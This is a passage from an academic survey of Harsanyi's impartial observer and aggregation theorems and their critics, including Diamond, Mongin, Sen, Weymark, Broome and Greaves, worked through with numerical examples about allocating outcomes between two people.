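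Broome responded differently in 1991, by including the method of allocation in the description of the outcome. Suppose that losing a fair toss leaves either Ben or Ana at 0.2, because the hospital at least took the loser's claim seriously, while being passed over leaves either of them at 0. The toss then scores (1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.6 and the gift 0.5, so Harsanyi's observer can prefer the toss without changing Harsanyi's formula. The observer now has to judge how much a fair procedure is worth to the person who loses.

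The condition also affects observers who don't care about fairness. Suppose Ana and Ben may inherit shares of a plot of land, and Carl thinks that any given share is equally good for either of them. Ana finds a 50% chance of the whole plot as good as half the plot for certain. Ben dislikes risk more, and finds the same chance only as good as a third of the plot for certain. Carl accepts both attitudes, so he would rather face this lottery as Ana than as Ben. Harsanyi's formula doesn't allow this preference, because it puts the lottery halfway between nothing and the whole plot for both of them. His observer therefore has to deny that equal shares are always equally good for Ana and Ben. Generalized utilitarianism allows Carl's view if φ is a straight line for Ana and a curve for Ben that turns 1/2 into 1/3.

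Concern for fairness can conflict with respect for people's attitudes to risk. Grant and colleagues imagine a society where everyone hates uncertainty about their own life, and an observer who hardly minds not knowing who he will be. This observer might prefer people to know their fates from birth, which is nearly the opposite of what Diamond wanted.

A weaker assumption is that the observer obeys independence for identity lotteries and for outcome lotteries separately. Together with the acceptance principle, this implies Harsanyi's utilitarian formula if the society has three or more people whose preferences are varied enough. With only two people, some observers satisfy all of these requirements without being utilitarians.

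### Letting the observer choose the probabilities

Rawls rejected the assumption that the observer has an equal chance of being each person, and gave up probabilities altogether. Mongin keeps probabilities but lets each observer have his own. The standard arguments that a rational person assigns probabilities don't determine which ones he should assign, so an observer who doesn't know his identity might think he is more likely to be one person than another.

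Mongin infers these probabilities from two rankings. In one, Carl compares lotteries that come with stated odds of being each person. In the other, he compares social states that give each person certain chances of various outcomes, but nobody tells him the odds of being Ana or Ben. Both rankings must satisfy the vNM axioms. If two social states differ only for Ben, Carl must rank them as Ben does. And if we consider only the possibility that he is Ben, his two rankings must agree. As long as Ana and Ben each prefer something to something else, Carl's moral ranking then has the form

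W(x) = π(Ana) v(x, Ana) + π(Ben) v(x, Ben),

and his preferences determine both probabilities uniquely.

For example, suppose that Carl's answers with stated odds give the table in the first section, and that without stated odds he finds x and y equally good. Compared with y, x gives him 5 more if he is Ana and 4 less if he is Ben, so he must think he has a 4/9 chance of being Ana. If he thought the chance was higher, he would rank x first. If he thought it was between 3/7 and 4/9, he would rank y first, and if he thought it was below 3/7, he would rank z first.

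These weights are no longer an arbitrary choice of scale, but they depend on the observer and are usually unequal. Even with uniform extended preferences, Carl and Dina could rank the policies differently because they assign different probabilities to being each person. In 1968, Pattanaik suggested using the aggregation theorem to combine the moral rankings of observers who disagree. Mongin points out that this can't be done here, because the theorem doesn't extend to people with different probabilities.

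Ana could reasonably complain that her interests count for less just because Carl suspects that he is Ben. Mongin grants that this conclusion may be unpalatable, but he still prefers not to assume equal weights at the outset. The economist Edi Karni made that assumption openly in 1998, with an axiom under which the observer gives everyone the same probability. It seems that ignorance alone doesn't support equal concern, and that the observer needs a separate moral reason to show it.

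Mongin also sketches a version that uses observed frequencies, which would give more weight to people whose tastes have common causes than to people whose tastes have rare ones. Observers who used the same frequencies would agree on the weights, but the weights would still be unequal. *The Impartial Observer under Uncertainty* (Berens and Chochua 2017) extends the theorem to cases where the affected people themselves have different beliefs and there are no agreed probabilities.

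### Asking the observer for fewer comparisons

Harsanyi's observer ranks every lottery over positions, including those in which he knows who he will be. Karni and Weymark (1998), in *An informationally parsimonious impartial observer theorem*, prove a version in which he needs preferences only over lotteries that give him an equal chance of being each person. He can compare social alternatives x and y given that equal chance, but he never has to say whether he would rather be one person under x or another under z.

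Carl's answers therefore contain no level comparisons. If we add 3 to each of Ben's numbers, the value of every lottery of this kind rises by 1.5 and Carl's ranking stays the same. He still makes unit comparisons, since his choice between x and y depends on whether Ana's gain of 5 outweighs Ben's loss of 4. This version would help an observer who found it easier to compare gains than whole lives, but it wouldn't help settle a dispute like the one between Carl and Dina, who disagree about units.

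### Utilitarianism without the independence axiom

Critics of expected utility theory often reject independence, the axiom that leads to adding up. But there is a way to derive Harsanyi's formula without assuming it for anybody. Suppose that outcomes are amounts of wealth, and that the observer satisfies four conditions:

- If he has an equal chance of being anyone, finds two policies equally good, and knows that people disagree about them, he thinks a lottery between them is at least as good as either. This is a weak form of Diamond's preference for the toss.
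- He treats accidents of birth and life chances alike.
- If a choice affects only one person, and he has some chance of being that person, he chooses as they would.
- He thinks two people with the same preferences and the same prospects are equally well placed. He also thinks the largest possible fortune is equally good for everyone, and the largest possible debt equally bad.

These conditions imply that everyone obeys independence after all and that the observer is a utilitarian. This is a surprising result of a concern for fair procedures, but Diamond's example shows how it happens. By the second condition, an equal chance of being either patient when Ana gets the kidney is exactly as good as being Ana and facing the toss, and exactly as good as being Ben and facing the toss. So the observer values the toss equally whichever patient he is, and values it the same as giving Ana the kidney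 outright. An observer who strictly prefers the toss must therefore give up the second condition.

Most of the comparison between people comes from the fourth condition, which gives everyone the same best and worst points and so fixes a zero and a unit for each person, much as structuralism does. The defence is that the largest fortune exceeds the combined wealth of the whole society, so the observer has no reason to prefer having it as one person rather than another. But someone in constant pain may be worse off than a healthy person even if both are immensely rich.

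### Utilitarianism without expected utility

McCarthy and colleagues drop every axiom of expected utility theory. They start with a single ranking of prospects, where a prospect gives a person's chances of ending up at various levels of welfare. The ranking applies to everyone and may have gaps. They then connect it to the ranking of policies with three axioms:

- If everyone faces the same prospect under one policy as under another, the policies are equally good.
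- If a policy guarantees that everyone will fare equally well, we rank it against others of that kind by the prospect that each person faces.
- Swapping people's places makes no difference, even if the swap depends on the result of a lottery.

Suppose policy x puts Ana at 10 and Ben at 2, and consider a coin toss that decides whether they swap places. The toss gives each of them an equal chance of 10 or 2, and the third axiom implies that it and x are equally good. The first axiom implies that this toss and one that puts both of them at 10 or both at 2 are also equally good. The second axiom lets us rank the latter toss by asking how good an equal chance of 10 or 2 is for one person. Harsanyi's observer asked the same question, but this argument doesn't require us to imagine anyone behind a veil of ignorance.

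How we rank the policies depends on how we rank prospects. Expected utility gives the order x, y, z. We could instead start from the worst outcome and add each step up, multiplied by the square of its probability. Then x is worth 2 + 8 × ¼ = 4, y is worth 5.25 and z is worth 3, so the order is y, x, z. Always giving priority to avoiding the worst outcome leads to leximin, which gives the same order. If we accept only what Carl and Dina agree on, we can't rank any of the three policies against each other.

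A drawback of giving up independence is that a gamble can be worse than a certain distribution even when every possible result of the gamble would be just as good. McCarthy and colleagues show this with the squared probabilities. For two people, the distributions (0, 0), (−1, 3) and (−2, 6) each have a value of 0, but a coin toss between the second and the third has a value of −0.25. If we rule out such cases for populations of every size, and assume that the ranking of prospects is complete and continuous, the ranking must again satisfy expected utility theory.

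None of these versions meets Diamond's objection, because the third axiom makes the toss exactly as good as the gift. McCarthy and colleagues call the family "quasi utilitarian" and recommend keeping the word "utilitarian" for members that satisfy independence. They also leave open where the single ranking of prospects comes from. It might reflect objective facts about welfare, ideal preferences that everyone agrees on, one planner's judgement or a social consensus. The theorem is therefore most useful to someone who has already solved the problem of comparing Ana's welfare with Ben's, or who can accept a ranking with many gaps.

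More recent work has weakened the assumptions of Harsanyi's aggregation theorem. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that the theorem's conclusion holds approximately when its assumptions nearly hold, and *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) covers people whose preferences are incomplete.

In the table below, v(x, i) is the observer's number for being person i under x, and n is the number of people.

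| Assumption dropped | Resulting formula | What the observer must still supply |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents of birth and life chances are equivalent | (1/n)[φ₁(U₁) + … + φₙ(Uₙ)] | A curve φᵢ for each person |
| Equal chance of being anyone | π₁v(x, 1) + … + πₙv(x, n) | His own probability of being each person |
| Preferences over all extended lotteries | Harsanyi's average | Unit comparisons, but not level comparisons |
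| Independence, with a weak preference for fair lotteries added | Harsanyi's average | The same best and worst points for everyone |
| All expected utility axioms | The ranking of an equal chance of each person's prospect | One ranking of prospects for everyone, possibly with gaps |

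## Deriving a weighted sum without an observer

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, also argued for adding up utilities in a way that doesn't ask anyone to imagine being somebody else. This argument, the aggregation theorem, should appeal to people who distrust judgements about imagined positions. It has three conditions:

- Each person's preferences over lotteries on policies obey expected utility theory.
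- Society's preferences over the same lotteries obey it too. (These can be the preferences of a government, or of anyone making a moral judgement.)
- Pareto indifference: if everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is society.

It follows that we can represent society's preferences by

W = w₁u₁ + … + wₙuₙ + c,

where uᵢ is person i's vNM utility, wᵢ is a fixed weight, and c is a constant that doesn't affect the ranking.

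### Why society has to add

Take a new policy, t, which gives Ana and Ben 5.5 each. A coin toss between x and z is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 1 = 5.5 to Ana and ½ × 2 + ½ × 9 = 5.5 to Ben, so both are indifferent between t and the toss. Society must be indifferent as well, and expected utility theory puts its utility for the toss halfway between its utilities for x and z. Therefore

W(t) = ½W(x) + ½W(z).

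This step doesn't compare Ana with Ben. If we doubled Ben's numbers, t would give him 11, and he would still be indifferent between t and the toss.

The general proof uses the same two facts. Pareto indifference implies that society's utility for a lottery can depend only on Ana's and Ben's expected utilities. Expected utility theory implies that society's utility for a mixture of two lotteries is the average of its utilities for each, weighted by their probabilities in the mixture. Only a weighted sum of Ana's and Ben's expected utilities, plus a constant, has both properties.

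Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use a pair of coin tosses to show where the adding comes from. Suppose some baseline policy leaves both people at 0. In one toss, heads gives Ana 10 and Ben 2, and tails leaves both at 0. In the other, heads gives Ana 10 and leaves Ben at 0, while tails gives Ben 2 and leaves Ana at 0. Each person has the same chances in both tosses, so society must be indifferent between them. If we set society's utility for the baseline at 0, then

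W(10, 2) = W(10, 0) + W(0, 2).

When only Ana's outcome varies, society's utility must change in proportion to hers, so W(10, 0) is 10 times her weight. Similarly, W(0, 2) is twice Ben's weight. The argument assumes we can combine any outcome for Ana with any outcome for Ben. Harsanyi relied on this assumption in 1955 but didn't state it until 1992. Later proofs avoid it, but then the weights may not be unique.

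Whatever the weights, t has to be exactly halfway between x and z. An egalitarian might want to rank t above both, as leximin does, since x leaves Ben at 2 and z leaves Ana at 1. But he also has to rank the coin toss. If he looks at its two possible results, both very unequal, he will think it worse than t even though Ana and Ben are indifferent. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that some philosophers accept the Pareto principle for certain outcomes and reject it for uncertain ones. If he looks instead at each person's expected utility, he will think the toss as good as t, and so better than either of its possible results. That violates expected utility theory, as a preference for the toss did in Diamond's kidney example.

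### The signs of the weights

Pareto indifference applies only when nobody has a strict preference. A society that subtracted Ben's utility from Ana's, which would give values of 8 for x, 0 for t, −1 for y and −8 for z, would satisfy it. A society that ignored Ben would also satisfy it.

Stronger Pareto conditions rule these out. If society must find one lottery at least as good as another whenever everyone does, we can choose weights that are not negative, though some may be zero. D'Aspremont and Mongin explain in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* that strong Pareto (one of the conditions that led to leximin) makes all the weights positive if it also covers lotteries. Harsanyi had already suggested this condition in a footnote to his 1955 article.

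Strong Pareto also restricts where society can rank y. A lottery that gives x with probability 0.44 and z otherwise is worth 4.96 to Ana and 5.92 to Ben. Both prefer y, which gives them 5 and 6, so society must also prefer y to the lottery. Therefore y can't be worse than both x and z, which is why no positive weight on Ana's numbers could put y last.

### What determines the weights

Any positive weights satisfy all the conditions. Here are the totals with equal weights and with half as much weight on Ana:

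| Policy | Ana | Ben | Equal weights | Ana's weight halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 10 | 2 | 12 | 7 |
| t | 5.5 | 5.5 | 11 | 8.25 |
| y | 5 | 6 | 11 | 8.5 |
| z | 1 | 9 | 10 | 9.5 |

In both columns of totals, t is halfway between x and z. The last column matches Dina's totals, which put x last instead of first, so the aggregation theorem can't settle her dispute with Carl. But the theorem reduces their dispute to a single ratio, or n − 1 ratios in a society of n people. Extended sympathy is one way to find these ratios.

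As in the impartial observer theorem, equal weights mean nothing until we have chosen a scale for each person. Sen objected that a formula whose weights depend on the utility functions we happen to choose isn't really utilitarian. d'Aspremont and Mongin respond by considering rules that apply fixed weights to whatever vNM scales they are given. If such a rule must also ignore people's names, the weights are equal. But doubling Ben's numbers may then change how the rule ranks the policies, so someone still has to choose his scale, and this choice amounts to a unit comparison.

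Philosophers disagree about whether the theorem involves comparisons between people. Harsanyi thought that a rational and impartial person must act as if he made them, even if he lacks the facts to make them objectively. Broome argued in 1987 that the theorem presupposes them. In 1971, Richard Jeffrey argued that we can derive them from a social ranking we judge to be fair. For example, if we are sure that x and y are equally good, Ana's weight must be 0.8. We then can't use the comparison to justify the ranking, since we derived the comparison from it. Jacob Nebel argued in 2022 that the theorem neither presupposes nor implies such comparisons, and Gustafsson and Kowalczyk agree, because the terms in the sum are contributions to society's utility. On this view, the sum can be meaningful even if it makes no sense to add Ana's good directly to Ben's.

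### The two theorems compared

| | Impartial observer theorem | Aggregation theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Who obeys expected utility theory | The observer, and therefore Ana and Ben | Ana, Ben and society |
| Link to Ana's and Ben's preferences | Acceptance principle | Pareto condition |
| Source of impartiality | Equal chance of being each person | None, unless we add a principle |
| Source of the comparison between people | The observer's extended preferences | Left open |
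| Result | Average of the observer's numbers | Weighted sum of individual utilities |

Carl's ranking of policies satisfies the conditions of both theorems. If Ana and Ben are both indifferent between two lotteries, then by the acceptance principle Carl is indifferent between them as Ana and as Ben, so he is also indifferent when he has an equal chance of being either. His formula is therefore one of the weighted sums that the aggregation theorem allows.

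To make the aggregation theorem impartial, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add the principle that two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. Suppose Carl is right about levels, so that 10 is the same level for Ana as for Ben, and so is 2. Giving Ana 10 and Ben 2 is then as good as the reverse. If k is Ana's weight and Ben's is 1, then 10k + 2 = 2k + 10, so k = 1. The principle is plausible, but we can't apply it without level comparisons, which someone who distrusts imagined positions must get from elsewhere. (Whether the resulting sum is a sum of welfare is a further question.)

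### Attempts to avoid comparing people

The structuralist method gets equal weights without an observer by giving everyone's utility the same range, from 0 to 1. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, derive this method from axioms. They require society to obey expected utility theory and strong Pareto and to ignore people's names. They also require that society's ranking of the available options, the menu, not depend on preferences about anything off the menu. Finally, removing an option must not change how society ranks the rest if everyone finds the removed option exactly as good as some lottery over the rest. If there are at least 2n + 4 possible options for n people, the only rule that satisfies these axioms adds up people's utilities after scaling each person's from their worst option on the menu to their best.

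When all four of our policies are available, y narrowly comes first and the others tie. Removing t doesn't change how the other three rank, because Ana and Ben each find t as good as a lottery over x and z. But Ana thinks z is worse than everything else, so the axiom doesn't require the ranking to stay the same when we remove z. If we remove it, x and y tie.

Peitler and Schlag prove a parallel theorem in which the ranking doesn't depend on the menu but can depend on preferences about unavailable options. Each person's scale then runs from their worst to their best possible option. They defend this with an example from David Pearce, in which four children would each get 1,001 toys instead of 1,000 if a fifth child's fatal illness went untreated. An extra toy counts for little on a scale that includes the possibility of one's own death. But the result depends on what counts as possible. If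 a possible disaster would put Ben at −91, his scale covers 100 points while Ana's still covers 9, and x beats y by 1.93 to 1.41.

The choice of weights can also affect practical policy. In one of Peitler and Schlag's examples, a monopolist charges students less than adults. Banning this would cut the students' consumer surplus (the amount they would have been willing to pay beyond the price) from $10,000 to $2,500 and raise the adults' from $61,250 to $80,000, so the total in dollars would rise. On scales from 0 to 1, however, students fall from 0.25 to about 0.06 while adults rise from 0.25 to about 0.33, so the ban lowers the total if the groups are the same size. Neither method shows that a student's loss matters more or less than an adult's gain, because adding dollars assumes that a dollar is equally valuable to everyone, and adding positions on the scales assumes that each person's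 whole range is equally valuable.

In *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis*, Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey (2024) consider the need to compare intensities of preference a central limitation of Harsanyi's theorem. They combine people's choices instead of their utilities. In their model, choices can be random, and if everyone would choose one option more often than another, society must do so too. This can justify judging a price change by the median amount that consumers would pay for it, instead of the mean. The median doesn't require comparisons of intensity, but it can favour a change that gains 51 people a dollar each and costs 49 people a thousand dollars each.

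### Agreeing for opposite reasons

Harsanyi applied the Pareto condition, which seems hard to reject, to lotteries whose probabilities everyone accepts. Suppose instead that Ana and Ben disagree about the probabilities. Policy g will have the same results as x if the harvest is good and the same results as z if it is bad. Ana thinks the chance of a good harvest is 0.8, and Ben thinks it is 0.2. Ana values g at 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1 = 8.2 and Ben values it at 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 9 = 7.6, so both prefer it to t. Yet no single probability of a good harvest would make g better than t for both of them, because g is better for Ana only if the probability is above ½ and better for Ben only if it is below ½.

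Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, argues that such agreement gives society no reason to share the preference. In his example, everyone in a poor country wants a bridge to its fast-growing neighbour. Some dislike the country's traditional way of life and expect the bridge to end it, while others love that way of life and expect the bridge to leave it intact. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, describe two gentlemen who both want to fight a duel. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and losing at −5, and each is at least 85 percent sure he will win.

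Suppose people differ in both beliefs and tastes, and society must have its own probabilities and utilities. Mongin showed that, under fairly weak technical assumptions, keeping the full Pareto condition by respecting every unanimous strict preference forces society to copy one person's probabilities or one person's utilities. Under strong Pareto, no suitable social preference exists. Mongin and Pivato (2018) say that, in essence, Harsanyi's theorems do not extend from known probabilities to uncertainty.

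Gilboa and colleagues therefore apply Pareto indifference only to options for which everyone agrees on the probability of each outcome. They prove that society's utility must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities, and its probabilities a weighted sum of individual probabilities. The argument about t still holds because everyone agrees on the coin's probabilities. If society gives Ana's and Ben's beliefs equal weight, its probability of a good harvest is ½, and it is indifferent between g and t.

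Mongin gives an example that casts doubt on averaging beliefs. An urn contains a few white balls, say 10 percent, and many black ones. Two people each draw a ball in private and put it back. Each then tells an observer that the number of white balls drawn is probably odd. Someone who had drawn a black ball would have said that it was probably even, so the observer can infer that both drew white and that the number is certainly even. But each person gives an even number a probability of 0.1, and so does any average of their beliefs. Agreement about probabilities can therefore also be misleading when people have different evidence.

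### Near agreement and reserved judgement

Real governments rarely follow the Pareto principle exactly. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* measures how much this matters. Suppose that whenever everyone finds one option at least as good as another, society's utility for the first is at most ε below its utility for the second. This is true exactly when some weighted sum of individual utilities with no negative weights, plus a constant, is always within ε/2 of society's utility. If the condition covers only cases where everyone is indifferent, the same bound holds, but the weights can be negative. Guaranteeing that all the weights are positive requires a more complicated condition.

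For example, a government might use equal weights but rate t at 11.4 instead of 11 because it likes equality. It would then prefer t to the coin toss by 0.4, although Ana and Ben are indifferent between them. If we add 0.2 to the sum of their utilities, the total is within 0.2 of the government's utility for every policy. So a government with a mild preference for equality can still be nearly utilitarian, but one with a strong preference can't. The result still doesn't determine the weights.

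*Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* drops the assumption that people can always compare two options. Each person has a set of utility functions and finds one lottery at least as good as another only if all the functions in that set agree. The paper's condition, Pareto*, requires that if nobody finds one lottery at least as good as another, society doesn't either. Suppose everyone's utility functions all rank some pair of outcomes the same way. Then Pareto* holds exactly when, for every way of picking one utility function from each person, society's set of utility functions includes a weighted sum of those picked, up to a constant. The weights can't be negative or all zero, but are otherwise unrestricted.

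Suppose Ana can't decide how much y is worth to her, within a range of 5 to 7, and some disastrous policy would leave both people at 0. With equal weights, the total for y ranges from 11 to 13. The total for x is 12, so society must reserve judgement between them. The ordinary Pareto principle requires each of society's utility functions to be a weighted sum of individual ones, but it doesn't require society to use every combination. Society could keep only the total of 13 and rank y first, even though Ana hasn't made up her mind.

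*Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) proves that Pareto* is also incompatible with respecting people's tastes when probabilities are uncertain, even if everyone considers the same set of probabilities possible.

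## Judging whether the summed numbers measure welfare

Under Harsanyi's theorems, we should add up or average vNM utilities, whereas utilitarians want to maximise welfare. Sen objected in the 1970s that the theorems don't show that vNM utility and welfare are the same. vNM utilities come from choices between lotteries, which depend on how people feel about risk as well as on how good the outcomes are.

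Suppose Carl's table gives the correct vNM utilities for Ana and Ben. Here is their total welfare on three assumptions about how welfare is related to those numbers:

| Policy | Welfare is the number itself | Welfare is its square root | Welfare is its square |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 12 | 4.58 | 104 |
| y | 11 | 4.69 | 61 |
| z | 10 | 4.00 | 82 |

If welfare is the square root of the original numbers, y produces the most welfare, but Harsanyi's observer still picks x because he adds up the original numbers. If welfare is their square, x produces the most, but z moves above y.

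We can't tell from Ana's choices which column is right. She finds y exactly as good as a 4/9 chance of x with z otherwise. If her welfare is the number itself, this lottery has the same expected welfare as y, so she is neutral about risks to her welfare. If it is the square root, y gives her 2.24 and the lottery gives her an average of 1.96, so she must like taking risks. If it is the square, y gives her 25 and the lottery gives her an average of 45, so she must be very cautious.

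The observer may therefore not be a utilitarian. If welfare is the square of the number, he is adding up square roots of welfare, which gives more weight to gains for people who are worse off. Philosophers call this view prioritarianism. If welfare is the square root of the number, he is adding up squares of welfare, which favours gains to the better-off.

As Greaves quotes him, Harsanyi accused Sen of wanting to choose policies as a utilitarian would while "carefully disguising the fact that we are utilitarians". Sen had already imagined a conversation in which someone with Harsanyi's views asks what welfare numbers could mean if they aren't vNM utilities. The other speaker answers that the numbers reflect his own views about people's welfare. He admits that he can't connect them to anyone's behaviour, but points out that Harsanyi can't connect his comparisons between people to behaviour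 either.

### Writing the same ranking as a product

Weymark (1991), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*, made Sen's criticism more formal. Under expected utility theory, we can represent Ana's preferences by a function whose expected value she maximises, but we don't have to. Any other function that ranks all the lotteries in the same order represents her preferences equally well.

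For example, we could replace each person's number for a policy with 2 raised to that power. For a lottery, we use 2 raised to the power of its expected utility. Ana and Ben still rank everything as before, but to get the observer's ranking we now have to multiply:

- x: 2¹⁰ × 2² = 4,096
- y: 2⁵ × 2⁶ = 2,048
- z: 2¹ × 2⁹ = 1,024

The policies are still ranked x, y, z, and the ranking of all lotteries over them is also unchanged. Whether the formula is a sum depends on which functions we use to represent people's preferences, and Weymark considered the use of vNM functions "arbitrary" (quoted in Fleurbaey and Mongin, 2015, *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*). We therefore can't call the ranking utilitarian just because someone has written it as a sum, though this doesn't show that the ranking is wrong.

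### Roemer's example

In a chapter of *Justice, Political Liberalism, and Utilitarianism* (2008), edited by Fleurbaey, Salles and Weymark, the economist John Roemer tries to illustrate the objection with the example of Alicia, who cares only about her own welfare. When she receives money for certain, her welfare is the square root of the amount. She is usually gloomy, but lotteries cheer her up, and while she faces one, her welfare is the square root of the average prize. An even chance of $100 or nothing is then as good for her as $50 for certain. She always prefers the lottery with the higher average prize, so we can use the amount of money as her vNM utility.

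Bogdan is exactly like Alicia, and both agree that a unit of welfare is worth the same in either life. Suppose they have $100 to share. If Harsanyi's observer gives them equal weight, he adds up the money and doesn't care how they divide it. If he gives them unequal weights, he wants the one with more weight to have all of it. A utilitarian would split it equally, because two people with $50 each have a total welfare of about 14.1, while one person with $100 and another with nothing have a total of 10.

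Roemer concludes that the impartial observer is not a utilitarian under Harsanyi's assumptions, so calling the observer one would require changing at least one of them. In the same volume, Blackorby, Donaldson and Weymark find that even if we can compare gains and losses between people, the aggregation theorem supports weighted utilitarianism only if we also insist on vNM utilities. They see nothing in expected utility theory to justify this requirement.

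The example has a weakness, because winning $100 in a lottery involves some excitement that being handed $100 does not, so these are arguably different outcomes that should have different utilities. But Roemer's point doesn't depend on the excitement. Alicia might rank lotteries in the same way just because she doesn't mind risking her welfare, and Harsanyi's assumptions don't rule this out.

### Bernoulli's hypothesis

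One could answer Sen directly by arguing that the first column of the table is right. This is the idea behind Bernoulli's hypothesis, named after Daniel Bernoulli, who seems to have assumed something like it in 1738. In the version relevant here, one prospect is better for a person than another if and only if it gives them more expected good. vNM utilities that represent what is better for Ana would then also measure how much better it is.

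Broome defended the hypothesis in *Weighing Goods* (1991) and returned to it in his chapter of the 2008 volume. He admits that it looks implausible at first, since it seems reasonable to accept a little less expected good in return for more safety. But this objection works only if we already know how to measure amounts of good, which Broome doubts. We understand fairly well what makes one life better than another, but much less well what would make it better by twice as much.

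So we have to construct a scale, and Broome thinks that lotteries provide the most natural one. He compares them to a balance. We say that an object weighs two pounds if it balances two one-pound objects. We could call the square of this number its weight instead without changing the order of the objects, but that would be an odd way to measure weight. Similarly, Ana accepts four chances of moving up from y to x in exchange for five chances of moving down from y to z, so it is natural to say that the step up is 5/4 as large as the step down.

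Broome notes that this choice of scale affects what utilitarians should do, so it isn't merely technical. Someone with a clear rival idea of how to measure good could use it to argue against him, but he doesn't think anyone has one. He rejects felt intensity of preference, for example, because he would rather be paid £120,000 than £119,950, and £119,950 than £119,900, but doesn't feel either preference.

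This defence of vNM utility does not support Harsanyi's comparisons between people, which Broome rejects. Bernoulli's hypothesis applies to one person at a time. It lets us compare Ana's gain from moving to x with her loss from moving to z, but not compare either with Ben's gains and losses. Carl and Dina can both accept it and still disagree about whose units are larger. Because Broome doesn't think preferences can settle such disagreements, he recommends keeping Harsanyi's formal arguments but applying them to what is good for people instead of what they prefer.

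*Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (Weymark 2005) responds to two attempts to defend Harsanyi using measurement theory, which studies when numbers can represent quantities such as length and weight. The first is due to Broome and Mathias Risse. Weymark concedes that it identifies a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had overlooked, but he denies that this gives us a compelling moral reason to use the vNM scale. The second, also Broome's, relies on facts about how strongly people prefer one thing to another, in addition to the axioms of expected utility. Such facts would let us build a scale, but Ana's choices between lotteries don't supply them.

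### Whether "well-being" ever had a scale

Greaves extends Broome's doubt about our idea of quantities of good. She argues that before economists developed decision theory in the 1940s, the word "well-being" probably did not refer to any one scale. If so, Sen and Weymark were asking Harsanyi to show that vNM utility matches a scale that didn't exist.

Her best analogy involves cubic boxes. Everyone can tell which of two boxes is bigger, but ordinary usage doesn't settle whether "twice as big" means having sides twice as long or having twice the volume. A box that is twice as big needs a doorway twice as wide only in the first sense. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern made a similar comparison with temperature. At first people could only rank temperatures, but thermometry later gave them a scale on which differences had a meaning.

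If well-being did have a scale of its own, it should be possible to say what the scale is. One can always take square roots of vNM utilities, but then the new scale is defined by the old one. Greaves knows of only three independent proposals:

- *Counting steps of happiness.* Suppose a person's happiness can change only in small steps, with a finite number between any two states. The difference in well-being is then the number of steps. This assumes that happiness is all that matters and that it really comes in steps. There might also be many more steps between two very happy states than between two unhappy ones that seem just as far apart.
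- *Measuring the brain.* If happiness depends on how fast certain neurons fire, or on the concentration of a hormone, we could use that number. Whether such a number exists is an unsettled question in neuroscience. Robert Sugden, another contributor to the 2008 volume, finds it incredible that the mind keeps a single account of its experiences, as a firm does of its revenue.
- *Adding up parts of a life.* Suppose health, housing, education and so on each contribute to a life independently of the others. We can then represent the person's good as a sum with a term for each, and the requirement that it be a sum fixes the scale. But the contributions probably aren't independent. A garden may be worth much less to someone who is too ill to go outside.

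To decide what a word such as "well-being" refers to, Greaves looks for the meaning that best fits how people use it, and she prefers natural meanings to contrived ones. vNM utility fits that use well because it comes from judgements about which risks are worth taking, and so reflects how much an outcome matters. A count of brain states need not reflect this. It is less clear which scale is more natural. Greaves tentatively concludes that "well-being" was indeterminate between vNM utility and some other scales. If so, Harsanyi should have said that he was choosing one of its possible meanings, just as a physicist might decide that "mass" will mean rest mass. Greaves grants that this choice would not settle how much weight each person's welfare gets.

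Alicia's case is also a problem for Greaves. Making an ambiguous word more precise shouldn't change what people already agree on, and Greaves herself treats it as obvious that a hundred dollars improves someone's life more if they are very poor than if they are comfortable. But on the vNM scale, a hundred dollars is worth the same to Alicia however much she has. Greaves can reply that her scale depends on which lotteries are better for Alicia, which may not be the ones Alicia prefers. But then we have to judge how much risk is good for Alicia, which is hard without already having some idea of how much she stands to gain and lose.

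### When an independent scale has to match

Fleurbaey and Mongin meet Sen's request by supposing that a classical utilitarian already has welfare numbers for Ana and Ben, can compare them, and ranks risk-free outcomes by their total. Each person's numbers must rank outcomes in the order that person prefers, but they need not be related to vNM utility.

The crucial assumption is that this utilitarian can extend the ranking to lotteries while obeying expected utility theory and Pareto indifference, as the aggregation theorem requires. Fleurbaey and Mongin also assume that welfare varies continuously and that people's welfare levels can vary independently of one another. From these assumptions, they prove that the welfare numbers are vNM utilities after all, up to the choice of zero and unit. Any other observer who satisfies the same conditions must rank policies by a weighted sum of these welfare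 numbers.

Suppose Ana gains one unit of welfare and Ben loses one. Total welfare hasn't changed, so a utilitarian ranks the two outcomes equally. By the aggregation theorem, some weighted sum of vNM utilities gives the same ranking, so this sum hasn't changed either. Ana's gain in weighted vNM utility must therefore equal Ben's loss, whatever levels they started from. This is possible only if a unit of welfare always corresponds to the same amount of weighted vNM utility.

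Square roots violate the assumption. Ana and Ben are both indifferent between policy t, which gives them 5.5 each, and a coin toss between x and z, so the theorem's conditions require t to rank between x and z. But if welfare is the square root of each number, t's total is 4.69, which is higher than the total for either x or z. A utilitarian who adds up the square roots therefore can't keep this ranking of riskless outcomes, obey expected utility theory and respect people's shared indifference all at once.

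This is a good answer to the charge that the aggregation theorem has nothing to do with utilitarianism, though it doesn't establish that the weights are equal. Fleurbaey and Mongin point out that critics can still reject the conditions, as Diamond did with his kidney example. Greaves, who discusses an earlier version of the paper, objects instead that the independent welfare numbers are "uninterpreted mathematics" until someone explains what they measure. But the proof doesn't depend on which scale the utilitarian has in mind. It shows that any scale suited to the utilitarian's purpose must agree with vNM utility, which seems to help Harsanyi even if Greaves is right.

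### A common unit

In August 2026, Caradonna and Raines offered another reply to the charge that vNM functions are an arbitrary choice. Their common unit is a rule for changing any situation by a given amount, written φₜ, where changing it by t and then by s is the same as changing it once by t + s. Everyone's utility function u must satisfy

u(φₜ(p)) = u(p) + t

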